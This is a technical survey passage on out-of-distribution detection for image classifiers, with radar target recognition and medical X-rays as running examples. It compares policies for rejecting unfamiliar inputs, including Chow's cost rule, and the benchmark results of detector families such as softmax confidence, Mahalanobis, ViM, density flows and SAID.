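Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that rejecting known classes in new conditions contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data. One of their examples is a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. It is trained on images from one source in the Valencia region of Spain, but has to work on images from other hospitals and machines. If it rejected every X-ray from a new hospital, it could be used only where its training images came from. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors, also treat known classes in new conditions as inputs to accept, on the grounds that a blurry image of a dog still shows a dog.

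The argument is even stronger for ATR, because field conditions rarely match those of the training flights. On MSTAR at 30°, the system in the table above would have to discard 847 correct labels to avoid 16 wrong ones.

Training a model to reject inputs can also make it worse at recognising targets. Outlier exposure trains a network to give uncertain answers to images from outside the task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that this often makes the model generalise more poorly under covariate shift. The paper also points out that designers build networks to ignore such changes. A convolutional network, for instance, responds to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the image. A designer who wants a network both to tolerate changed conditions and to reject images because of them may be training it towards opposite goals.

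However, the policy sets a target for the model without showing whether the model has met it. Shaya's network mislabelled 77% of images from new scenes, and those labels would still be wrong if a user accepted them because the vehicles belong to known classes. A hospital in Hannover might well want a model that works on its X-rays but still refuse to use one that nobody has checked there.

*OpenOOD v1.5* counts known classes in changed conditions as in-distribution because their labels are on the list, but its mathematics supports this policy less clearly than the blurry dog example does. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as out-of-distribution if nearly all of it lies in a region where the training distribution has practically no probability. Images at 45° could meet that definition for a model whose training process only produced images at 17°. The policy is reasonable for testing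 whether a detector responds only to new classes, but it is a poor reason for an operator to trust a label.

### The case for rejecting failures

A wrong label harms the user, whatever made the image unfamiliar. On this basis, Yang and colleagues separate new-class detection from failure detection in *ImageNet-OOD*. A new-class detector should accept every image of a known class in any conditions, while a failure detector should accept only images the model classifies correctly, because it shouldn't be penalized for rejecting an error. Failure detection needs no special rule for new classes, since any label the model gives them is wrong. It also covers mistakes in familiar conditions, where neither kind of shift is present, such as labeling a T-72 at 15° as a BMP-2.

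Averly and Chao propose a single criterion for both shifts. Their "model-specific" approach, as *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes it, uses the model's prediction to decide whether an image is out-of-distribution. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) points out that whether to exclude an image therefore depends on which model will process it.

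This makes detectors harder to compare. If retraining raised the MSTAR classifier's accuracy at 45° from 76% to 95%, the number of images to flag would fall from 208 to 44, and those 44 might be the hardest ones. The detector's AUROC could then go down even though the system had improved. This isn't much of an objection for someone choosing a system to deploy, because they will use one particular model and need to know about its errors. But an AUROC for failure detection is hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy.

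Lucky guesses are a more serious problem. A network that guesses among three classes is right a third of the time, and each correct guess makes its input count as acceptable. Shaya's networks also correctly classified most of the MSTAR chips with the vehicle removed. If correctness is the only criterion, a detector should accept the chips they got right, even though those chips contain only grass.

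Judging the probability of an error instead of the outcome on each image avoids much of this. A pure guess among three classes has a two-thirds chance of being wrong, even when it happens to be right. But the probability has to refer to the conditions in which the system will work, because on the old grass the background cue gives the right answer most of the time.

### The case for staying inside the envelope

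When the system has to act, nobody knows whether the label is right. The operator can only know how the model did on earlier images taken in similar conditions. If there were no such images, the operator can't tell a correct label at 45° from a lucky guess, so a supporter of the envelope policy would reject the label.

The policy depends on good tests. Ross and Mossing (1999) report that the MSTAR programme came to understand better which aspects of independence are critical in evaluation. The DSIAC result shows the risk of testing without independence. A tester who relied on the 99.6% would put night-time images at 2 km inside the envelope because the model did well on frames from videos used to train it.

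Testing enough conditions requires many images. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in one condition is below 5%, the tester needs 59 independent images even if the model makes no mistakes, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. ATRNet-STAR has four depression angles, five scenes, two bands and four polarisations, which makes 160 combinations and requires 9,440 images. Varying the weather or hiding part of a vehicle would add to this total. The real requirement is also higher because images at neighbouring headings can be near-duplicates, which don't count as independent.

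Testing only the two ends of a range can miss a drop in accuracy between them. In Shaya's results, networks trained at 15° and 60° scored 72.6% on held-out images at those angles, but only 57.9% at 30° and 56.9% at 45°.

Each class also needs its own envelope. In Shaya's experiments with ten vehicle types missing from the training data at the test angle, accuracy on the other 30 types was between 69% and 86%. Overall accuracy at that angle could look acceptable if the test contained few of the missing types. Shaya proposes using the known radar angle to compute the gap between the image's angle and each candidate class's nearest angle in the library, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

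The system has to check the gap for every class the vehicle might be, not only the class it is about to report. At large gaps, Shaya's networks mostly mislabeled types that had no training images at the test angle as types that did. The gap for the reported class is then zero, so a system that checked only that class would accept the wrong label. But when the system checks every possible class, a single type with no training images at an angle can make it reject all 40 types at that angle, unless something else rules that type out. Shaya calls the networks' wrong labels confident but reports no confidence scores, so his experiment doesn't show whether a score would have caught them.

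Some changes don't appear in any record. Anthony and colleagues studied ink marks on photographs of skin lesions, which the medical metadata doesn't mention, so a system can detect them only from the image. Fuel drums on a tank are similar, since the flight log records the depression angle but not the tank's configuration. Checking the conditions also doesn't reveal a new class. A HMMWV on open grass at 17° is inside the envelope in every respect except its class, which the model has never learned.

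The main objection to the policy is that it discards many correct labels. If the envelope ends at 17°, an operator who flies at 30° gets no labels from a model that would have been right 98% of the time. The strength of this objection depends on how harmful a wrong label is compared with no label.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, a standard result on classification with an option to reject, makes the comparison explicit. Let a wrong label cost C_w, a rejection C_r and a correct label nothing. If the label for an image has probability e of being wrong, accepting it costs e × C_w on average and rejecting it costs C_r. Rejecting is cheaper when

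$$e > \frac{C_r}{C_w}$$

All the costs and error rates in the rest of this example are illustrative. If a wrong label costs 100 and a rejection 5, the system should reject an image when the probability of error exceeds 5%. In light rain, with an error rate of 2%, accepting costs 2 on average, so the system accepts. At a steep angle, with an error rate of 20%, accepting costs 20, so it rejects. For a new class the label is certain to be wrong and accepting costs 100. The decisions change with the costs:

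| Cost of a wrong label | Cost of a rejection | Reject above | Light rain, 2% error | Steep angle, 20% error | New class, 100% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 100 | 25 | 25% | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 5 | 10 | Never | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The decision depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Dividing the cost of rejection by five has the same effect as multiplying the cost of an error by five, and either change reverses the decision on light rain. The last row might apply to labels that only help to sort an archive, where a wrong label does little harm but someone has to spend time on each rejected image. In that case, accepting even an image of a new class is better than rejecting it.

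Now suppose 1,000 images arrive: 600 in familiar conditions with an error rate of 0.5%, 300 in light rain, 80 at a steep angle and 20 of new classes. To keep the comparison simple, assume that the system recognises every new class as new. Nobody has tested the model in rain or at the steep angle, so the envelope contains only the familiar conditions. With a wrong label at 100, the total costs are:

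| Policy | Rejection costs 1 | Rejection costs 5 | Rejection costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 2,520 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Envelope | 700 | 2,300 | 10,300 |
| Chow's rule, applied to each condition | 700 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Failure detection without any mistakes | 45 | 225 | 1,125 |

Chow's rule leads to the same decisions as the envelope policy when the penalty for rejection is low, and the same decisions as the generalisation policy when it is high. The two camps may therefore disagree partly because they have different applications in mind. The last row cannot be achieved in practice, because it requires knowing which individual labels are wrong, but a good per-image score could close part of the gap. If half the steep-angle images have an error rate of 3% and the other half 37%, the average is still 20%, but a system that can distinguish the two halves should accept the first.

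At a rejection cost of 5, Chow's rule does better than the envelope policy by 900, entirely because it accepts the 300 images taken in rain. But the rule was given the 2% error rate, and a supporter of the envelope policy would ask where that figure came from. If the rate in rain were really 20%, accepting those images would cost 6,000, compared with 1,500 for rejecting them. Chow's rule can account for this uncertainty. If the designers think the rate is either 2% or 20%, with probability r for the higher one, the expected rate is 2% + 18% × r, which exceeds 5% when r is above one in six. Designers who put r above that should reject the images until the rate has been tested. If the test shows 2%, light rain belongs inside the envelope, and "found acceptable" means an error rate below C_r/C_w.

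An out-of-distribution detector's score ranks images by familiarity, but it doesn't give the error probability that the rule requires. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change the AUROC, so the AUROC can't be used to find which score corresponds to a 5% chance of error. To find that score, the tester needs labelled images from the conditions in question, because the same score could go with many more mistakes at 45° than at 15°.

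The probability also depends on how common new classes are. Suppose the model mislabels 4% of the known vehicles among images with a particular score. If 1% of the images with that score show new classes, the overall error rate is 1% + 99% × 4% = 4.96%, and the system should accept. If 2% do, the rate is 5.92%, and it should reject. The images and scores could look the same in both cases. An area with more vehicles from new classes may therefore need a stricter threshold, even in perfect weather.

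Costs vary between mistakes as well. If the system only confuses two tanks at a steep angle, and the user treats them almost alike, each error might cost 10 instead of 100. Accepting then costs 2 on average, less than the 5 for a rejection. If the system mistakes civilian trucks for tanks in light rain, at a cost of 1,000 per error, accepting costs 20 on average, and the system should reject those images even though it is right 98% of the time. The cost of a rejection isn't fixed either. Yang and colleagues assume in the full-spectrum paper that a human takes over the rejected images. The envelope policy in the example sends 400 of every 1,000 images to the analysts, compared with 100 under Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 5. If the analysts can handle only 200, the rest have to wait, and each further rejection costs more.

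## Which detectors respond to which kind of shift

A detector suits a rejection policy only if its score falls on the images the policy rejects. If the system should accept known vehicles in any conditions, the score should fall for a HMMWV at 17° and stay high for a T-72 at 45°. If the system should stay inside a validated envelope, the score should fall for both. A detector's formula shows roughly what changes its score, and experiments on photographs since 2022 have tested this in practice.

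Most detectors reuse numbers that the classifier computes anyway. Its second-to-last layer outputs a feature vector h, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Its last layer turns h into one number per class, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k$$

Here w_k and b_k are weights the network learned for class k. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar image.

### Classifier confidence

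The simplest detector uses the largest softmax share as its score. Two later ones, maximum logit and energy, work on the logits directly:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad s_{\text{logit}}=\max_k z_k,\qquad s_{\text{energy}}=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Taking the logarithm of the first score shows how the three are related:

$$\log s_{\text{softmax}} = s_{\text{logit}} - s_{\text{energy}}$$

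Softmax confidence therefore depends only on the gaps between logits. If every logit drops by 3, softmax confidence stays the same, while the other two scores drop by 3.

A change in conditions can strongly affect the energy score without putting the label in much doubt. Suppose a classifier gives an image of a T-72 logits of 10 for T-72, 4 for BMP-2 and 2 for a truck, so softmax confidence is 99.7%. If blur halves all three logits, confidence falls only to 93.6%, but the maximum logit falls from 10 to 5 and the energy score from 10.0 to 5.1. Whether the system then flags the image depends on how widely each score varies among familiar images.

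Softmax confidence drops if a new class resembles several known classes about equally. The other two scores drop if the new class has few of the features that the network associates with any class. All three scores can miss a new vehicle that closely resembles one known vehicle. If a HMMWV's features match those of an M113, the M113 logit is high and the others are low, just as for a real M113.

### Distance between features

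Feature-distance detectors compare h with the feature vectors of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector stores the mean vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes:

$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}}=-\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance matrix divides the squared distance in each direction by the variance of the training features in that direction. A step of 3 units adds 1 to the total where the variance is 9, but 36 where the variance is 0.25. If the features of known vehicles vary widely along the direction associated with heading, for example, the detector gives little weight to differences along that direction, even when a new class causes them.

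The nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the test image to its k-th nearest training image, whose scaled vector is n_k:

$$s_{\text{neighbour}}=-\left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}-n_k\right\rVert$$

Scaling removes the overall magnitude of the features, so halving every entry of h would leave this score unchanged, although it would roughly halve the logits.

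ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the energy score with a distance. It finds the subspace that contains most of the variation in the training features, and calls the part of h outside it the residual r. Its ranking of images is the same as that of

$$s_{\text{ViM}}=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-\alpha\lVert r\rVert$$

where α is a constant that puts the two terms on a similar scale. The score falls if the logits weaken or if the image produces a combination of features that was rare in training. Because ViM uses both, some papers count it as a confidence method and others as a feature method.

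A steeper radar angle and a new vehicle both change the features h, so feature distance can respond to class alone only if training has made h insensitive to everything else.

### Density and reconstruction

A density model learns how probable whole images are, usually without class labels. One type, the normalizing flow, uses an invertible network f to turn random numbers z from a simple distribution into an image x = f(z). Its score is

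$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(z)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

The determinant corrects for how much f stretches the space around z.

An image can have high density and still be atypical. A 32 × 32 colour photograph has 3,072 colour values. If each were drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the point of highest density would be all zeros, a blank grey image, but random draws would lie about 55 units away from it. The blank image's log density would be 1,536 above the average, or about 39 standard deviations, so a detector that flags only low densities would accept it. Flows trained on photographs have a similar weakness with blurred images, because each pixel in a smooth image is easy to predict from its neighbours.

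CovariateFlow, the model in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, addresses this in two ways. It splits the image into a blurred version x_L and the remaining fine detail x_H, and models only p(x_H | x_L), the detail to expect given the coarse scene. It also flags densities that are too high as well as too low, and adds a second measure, the length of the density's gradient:

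$$\text{NSD}(x)=\left|\frac{\log p(x)-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right|+\left|\frac{\lVert\nabla_x\log p(x)\rVert-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right|$$

The means and standard deviations come from the training images. A high NSD (normalized score distance) indicates an unfamiliar image, so the familiarity score is −NSD. In the example with 3,072 numbers, the gradient length is about 55 for a typical draw and 0 for the blank image, so both terms would flag the blank image.

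Reconstruction models instead try to reproduce the image. If R(x) is the reproduction and d measures the difference between two images, the score is

$$s_{\text{reconstruction}}=-d\bigl(x,R(x)\bigr)$$

A network trained on clean images is expected to reproduce unfamiliar ones badly. A diffusion model reproduces an image by adding noise and then removing it, while a variational autoencoder compresses the image and expands it again.

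The researchers trained these models on clean photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and from 200 classes of ImageNet. They then tried to detect photographs of the same classes with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The table gives the average AUROC over five severity levels, with clean images as the acceptable group.

| Model and score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes |
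|---|---|---|
| GLOW, an earlier flow: log density | 57.7% | 36.2% |
| GLOW: gradient length | 41.6% | 51.0% |
| GLOW: NSD | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| CovariateFlow: log density | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| CovariateFlow: gradient length | 45.5% | 61.8% |
| CovariateFlow: NSD | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| Diffusion reconstruction | 67.5% | 62.9% |
| Variational autoencoder | 48.9% | 39.3% |

Log density was very sensitive to noise but stayed high for blurred and recoloured images. Gradient length showed the opposite pattern, so combining the two improved detection. Diffusion reconstruction detected noise and blur but was poor at detecting colour changes. The autoencoders detected noise better than blur because they mainly reproduce the coarse content of an image.

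Even CovariateFlow is unreliable on slight distortions. Its AUROC was 65.9% and 64.2% on the mildest distortions, and 81.7% and 80.0% on the most severe. At a threshold that passes 95% of clean images, it also passes about 60% of the distorted ones.

These results apply to a narrower kind of covariate shift than a change of radar angle. The paper defines covariate shift as a change in fine detail while the distribution of coarse content stays the same. A noisier receiver could fit that definition, but a T-72 imaged at 45° doesn't, because the shape of its shadow and the layout of its bright points change too. Those are changes in coarse content, which would count as semantic under the paper's definition. A HMMWV imaged by the same radar on the same grass might have much the same grain and sharpness as the training images, in which case a model of fine detail would be unlikely to flag it.

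### New classes without a change of conditions

If new classes also come from a different camera or website, a detector can score well by responding to the change of source instead of the new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* therefore draws its new classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection gathered in the same way as the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Yang and colleagues filtered candidates through the WordNet hierarchy, then chose classes by hand and reviewed the images, which left 31,807 photographs of 637 new classes. They removed all organisms because WordNet's categories for living things overlap inconsistently. The known classes include many animals, so this removal leaves a difference between the two sets that could help a detector slightly.

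They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The nine included those described above and Max-Cosine, which compares the direction of h with that of each class's weights. Two others, ReAct and ASH-B, modify h before computing a score. ReAct caps unusually large entries, and ASH-B removes most entries and sets the rest to a common value.

The next table gives AUROC averaged over the 13 networks. Every column uses the same new classes but different acceptable known images. ImageNet-C contains photographs with noise, blur and similar damage; ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions; and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

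| Detector | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
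| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

On ordinary photographs, the best newer detector beat softmax confidence by only 0.9 points. The gains were much larger on OpenImage-O, a set of new classes from another source, where ASH-B beat softmax confidence by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM did no better than softmax confidence and ASH-B did slightly worse. Much of their advantage on OpenImage-O may therefore have come from responding to the change of source rather than to the new classes.

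An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually scores a new class as more familiar than a known one. For a random pair of images, one of a known class from ImageNet-R and one of a new class from ImageNet-OOD, the Mahalanobis detector makes this error 62.2% of the time and softmax confidence makes it 52% of the time. Changing the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. Reversing the score would raise the Mahalanobis AUROC on ImageNet-R from 37.8% to 62.2%, but would lower it on ordinary photographs from 64.8% to 35.2%. In the four-cell radar test, the equivalent comparison is between known vehicles at 30° and a T-72 at 15°.

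The Mahalanobis figure is low for two reasons. It fell 27.0 points from ordinary photographs to ImageNet-R, less than the 31.8 points softmax confidence lost, but it started 15 points lower because Mahalanobis was worse at detecting new classes. Energy and ViM lost 41.0 and 43.9 points. They detect new classes about as well as softmax confidence does, but respond more strongly to style.

Energy, ViM and ReAct detected known classes in a new style (ImageNet-R) better than they detected new classes, even at similar distances from the training photographs. The researchers controlled for distance because ImageNet-R might be further from the training photographs than the new classes are. They divided both sets into 100 groups by distance to the nearest training image, measured with a separate network trained without labels on other photographs.

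A photograph of an ostrich shows the same effect. The classifier recognised the bird with nearly 100% confidence, and the detectors scored the image as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. In a zoomed-in version, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, which ranked it above 95.3% of the new-class images. But the energy score ranked it above only 83.7% of them, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. This is one image, chosen as an illustration, but it matches the arithmetic of the logit example.

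The researchers also tested detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a detector should score no image as more familiar than another. New classes did score at about chance. But blurred photographs scored as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs as more familiar, so part of the response to blur and noise comes from how pixels pass through the network rather than from learning. This effect can't explain the results for ImageNet-R, because untrained networks tended to score those images as more familiar, while trained networks scored them as less familiar.

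### Failure detection on the same images

The detectors rank differently when the goal is to flag errors. Yang and colleagues rescored the same images, treating an image as one to accept only if it belonged to a known class and the network had labelled it correctly. With ordinary photographs, softmax confidence reached 86.9%, ahead of Max-Cosine at 84.8%, maximum logit at 84.1%, energy at 83.1% and ViM at 82.5%. Mahalanobis reached 65.9% and nearest neighbour 55.0%. With ImageNet-R as the source of known images, softmax confidence reached 76.1%, energy 66.4% and Mahalanobis 58.4%. Softmax confidence came first in every comparison in the study.

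Maximum logit beats softmax confidence by 0.7 points at finding new classes but loses by 2.8 at finding failures, even though new classes count as failures too. To explain this, the researchers compared how the two detectors ranked each group of images. The new-class images had almost the same ranks under both. Maximum logit gained its advantage by giving higher scores to images of known classes that the network had mislabelled. This improves its result on a new-class test, since those images belong to known classes, but a user who wants to avoid wrong labels would want them flagged.

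Softmax confidence is therefore the baseline against which other failure detectors should be compared, at least with convolutional networks and photographs. It responds to uncertainty about the label, which is more closely related to the probability of error than distance from the training images is.

### Mixing ordinary and changed known images

Full-spectrum tests count both ordinary and changed images of known classes as acceptable, which matches the policy of accepting every known class. Yang and colleagues introduced the name in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and their digit test shows how much the choice of acceptable images matters.

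The researchers trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used letters from the notMNIST set as new classes. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 88.8% when only MNIST digits counted as acceptable images. The AUROC fell to 32.5% when the researchers added photographs of house numbers and scanned postal digits to the acceptable images. With clothing images as the new classes, the same addition lowered it from 99.4% to 39.7%.

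The drop depends on the mixture as well as the detector. AUROC for a pooled group is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size. The acceptable group contained 10,000 MNIST digits, 26,032 house numbers and 9,298 postal digits, so 78% of it came from changed conditions. If both tests used the same network and pooled all images, the changed digits on their own must have had an AUROC of

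$$\frac{32.5-0.22\times 88.8}{0.78}\approx 17\%$$

With the same detector and images, a test with equal numbers of ordinary and changed digits would then have given about 53%. A full-spectrum figure therefore means little without the proportions, and separate figures for each condition are more useful to someone whose field conditions have a different mix.

Energy did even worse than softmax confidence on the letters, at 25.5%, while Mahalanobis reached 79.1%. In *ImageNet-OOD*, by contrast, Mahalanobis was among the weakest detectors. One likely reason for the difference is that the researchers tuned it on 1,000 notMNIST letters, so it had examples of the new classes it was meant to detect. The digit network also had only ten classes to model instead of 1,000.

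The same pattern appears, less strongly, on photographs of objects. With CIFAR-10 as training data, and distorted and higher-resolution images of the same ten classes counted as acceptable, the average AUROC for similar new classes was 71.6% for softmax confidence, 65.9% for energy and 72.5% for Mahalanobis. On chest X-rays, where images from other hospitals counted as acceptable, softmax confidence scored 11.3% against CT scans. Mahalanobis, again tuned on some CT images, scored 81.2%. The paper reports results without the changed images only for digits, so it is unclear how much the images from other hospitals contributed to the 11.3%.

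The digit test also shows that a high score on a standard benchmark can mislead, because a detector could score almost perfectly without using information about digits. The researchers built a density model from only the average and spread of each channel in the network's first layer. These statistics describe image style and contain very little information about which object is present. With MNIST as the only acceptable group, the model still scored 99.8% on letters and 99.9% on clothing.

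Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test at a larger scale in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They used a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For the full-spectrum version, they added ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same classes. Near new classes are those that are hard to detect, and far ones are easier.

| Detector | Near, ordinary known images | Near, full spectrum | Far, ordinary known images | Far, full spectrum |
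|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm (size of a gradient in the network) | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE (match between h and a stored class pattern) | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Most of the detectors tested lost more than 10 points on new classes close to the known ones. MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related classes, lost the least, falling 6.7 points from 72.9% to 66.2%.

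The network's accuracy on the known images fell from 76.2% in the standard test to 54.4% in the full-spectrum one. A perfect full-spectrum detector would therefore accept a set of images, 46% of which the network mislabels. A lower full-spectrum AUROC counts against a detector meant to find new classes, but some of the rejections that lower it are of mislabeled images, which a user would want rejected.

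On near classes, improving the classifier helped more than switching between the three detectors. Training with AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of each image, raised full-spectrum AUROC on near classes with SHE from 61.2% to 69.7%, and accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5%. On far classes, the choice of detector mattered more. AugMix raised AUROC with softmax confidence only from 72.3% to 74.6% and barely changed it with SHE, while switching from softmax confidence to GradNorm without AugMix raised it to 83.5%.

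### The network matters as much as the formula

All 13 networks in *ImageNet-OOD* were convolutional. In 2026, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared detectors on a ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. With ordinary ImageNet photographs as the acceptable group, the two networks ranked the families in opposite orders:

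| Detector | ResNet-50, eight new-class sets | Transformer, eight new-class sets | ResNet-50, SSB-Hard | Transformer, SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.1% | 70.8% | 72.1% | 58.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.2% | 75.3% | 72.5% | 64.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 74.0% | 89.4% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.2% | 87.4% | 56.4% | 64.9% |
| ViM | 89.3% | 89.3% | 65.2% | 70.7% |

The average over eight sets includes easy cases such as handwritten digits and chest X-rays, which differ from ImageNet photographs in much more than class. SSB-Hard is a fairer test of new classes because it comes from ImageNet-21K, and the reversal appears there too. Mahalanobis's weak 2023 results therefore shouldn't count against using it on a transformer. Someone choosing a detector for an ATR system should test it on the network the system uses.

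The same paper introduces a detector called SAID, which uses several layers of the classifier instead of only the last ones. It works in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the classifier, without changing it, and record the activations at several layers.
2. For each layer, train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that encodes the activations as a list of features, keeps only the k strongest, and reconstructs the activations from those.
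3. Store the average code of each known class at each layer.
4. For a new image, compare its code at each layer with the average code of the class that the classifier predicted.

If u_l is the image's code at layer l and m_l is the average code for the predicted class, the score is the average cosine similarity over the set L of layers:

$$s_{\text{SAID}}=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{u_l\cdot m_l}{\lVert u_l\rVert\,\lVert m_l\rVert}$$

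On the transformer, SAID averaged 92.4% on the new-class sets, three points above the best of the seven other detectors. On the ResNet-50, it averaged 89.6%, compared with 89.3% for ViM. Its advantage came largely from the easy sets. On SSB-Hard, it only tied for first on the transformer, at 72.6%, and it scored well below maximum logit on the ResNet-50, at 64.3%. The comparison does not include softmax confidence.

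SAID also had the best average on covariate shift, but Karmacharya and colleagues count known classes in changed conditions as images to flag. They test each kind of shift separately against ordinary photographs, so their results don't show whether SAID would rank a changed known class above a new one. If SAID's score falls for both, as it did in these tests, it suits the envelope policy better than a policy of accepting all known classes.

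The layer in which an image stands out most gives some information about what changed, but it doesn't reliably distinguish semantic novelty from covariate shift. Damaged photographs from ImageNet-C stood out most in earlier layers, but so did Textures, whose classes are new. ImageNet-R and NINCO, another hard set, both stood out most in the last layer, although only NINCO has new classes. The depth at which an image looks unusual seems to depend on whether fine detail or overall content has changed, and either can happen in both kinds of shift.

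Karmacharya and colleagues also used a vision-language model to name individual features, based on the 25 training images that most activated each one. The named features matched the content of ordinary images better than the content of images with either kind of shift. An analyst might use these names to investigate an alarm, but a mismatch alone doesn't show which kind of shift caused the alarm.

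### Unusual objects that match the target in colour

A shift can also affect only part of an image. Anthony and colleagues tested detectors on images with an added object, such as an ink mark on a photograph of skin. Surprisingly, detection usually worked better when the mark was similar in colour to the region that the classifier used for its decision. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

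They trained classifiers on skin photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts, and used photographs with ink or charts as the images to detect. They also recoloured the charts digitally to make sure that the difference came from colour and not from another property of the photographs. In total, they tested 40 detectors with 3,795 combinations of settings on seven benchmarks, including chest X-rays and photographs of pills and metal nuts.

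On the real skin images, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for confidence-based detectors when the colour differed from that of the lesion. Individual feature-based methods lost between 1.5 and 15.8 points.

Confidence-based methods lose less when a mark's colour changes because they are worse at detecting such marks to begin with. On colour charts, the best feature-based method scored 97.0% for colours close to the lesion and 95.5% for other colours, while no confidence-based method exceeded 77% for either.

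A second experiment changed the target instead of the object. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, where the heart is bright. The researchers placed small squares of varying brightness on the images. Mahalanobis AUROC fell by an average of 6.3 points from the brightest squares to the darkest. When they darkened the hearts in all the images and retrained the classifier, the pattern reversed, and AUROC fell by 4.3 points from the darkest squares to the brightest. This is stronger evidence than the ink marks alone, because the squares were the same and only the appearance of the heart had changed.

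Differences in ink colour moved the features mostly in directions that already had high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47). The Mahalanobis detector divides by that variance, so a large change in colour adds little to the distance, which may explain the gap. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several methods. Varying colours at random during training didn't narrow it consistently, and a strong version of this training lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

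Marks that a detector misses can still reduce the classifier's accuracy. Purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9, although both were among the harder colours to detect. Across ink colours, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and the Mahalanobis AUROC was only 0.39, but this is a rough estimate because the published results list only four colours.

None of the seven benchmarks uses radar or infrared images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect occurs there. Brightness would have to replace colour, as it did in the X-rays. If a radar classifier relies on the bright points of a vehicle, a detector might respond more to fuel drums, which add bright returns, than to an obstacle that darkens part of the hull. But MSTAR classifiers also rely on the ground, which could change this prediction. A proper test would need the same added object at several brightness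 levels and a check of which region the classifier uses. MSTAR's variants, such as fuel drums or missing side skirts, don't come in matched bright and dark versions. Simulated patches would be easier to produce but would lack the layover and shadow of a real object.

### Detector families compared

The table combines the formulas with the results on photographs and medical images. How the families behave on radar and infrared may differ.

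| Family | Response to a new class | Response to covariate shift | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Moderate. Newer methods barely improve on it with convolutional networks. | Mostly to changes that put the label in doubt. Best of the nine detectors in *ImageNet-OOD* for finding errors. | A new class that closely resembles one known class |
| Maximum logit and energy | About the same on convolutional networks, weaker than feature distance on a transformer | Stronger than softmax confidence, even when the label stays correct | A new class with strong features of one known class |
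| Mahalanobis and nearest neighbour | Weak on convolutional networks with hard new classes, better on a transformer | Often strong, whether or not the change harms accuracy | For Mahalanobis, changes in directions where training features already vary widely |
| ViM | Similar to energy on convolutional networks, much better on a transformer | Strong, because weaker logits and unusual features both lower the score | A new class with strong logits and ordinary features |
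| Sparse autoencoder (SAID) | Strong on easy new classes, no clear advantage on hard ones | Strong, with the same score falling for both kinds of shift | A new class that activates the same features as the predicted class |
| Density and reconstruction | Probably weak if the sensor and background stay the same | Strong for some changes in noise, blur or colour, depending on the score | A new vehicle with familiar image texture |

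## Why near shifts defeat most detectors

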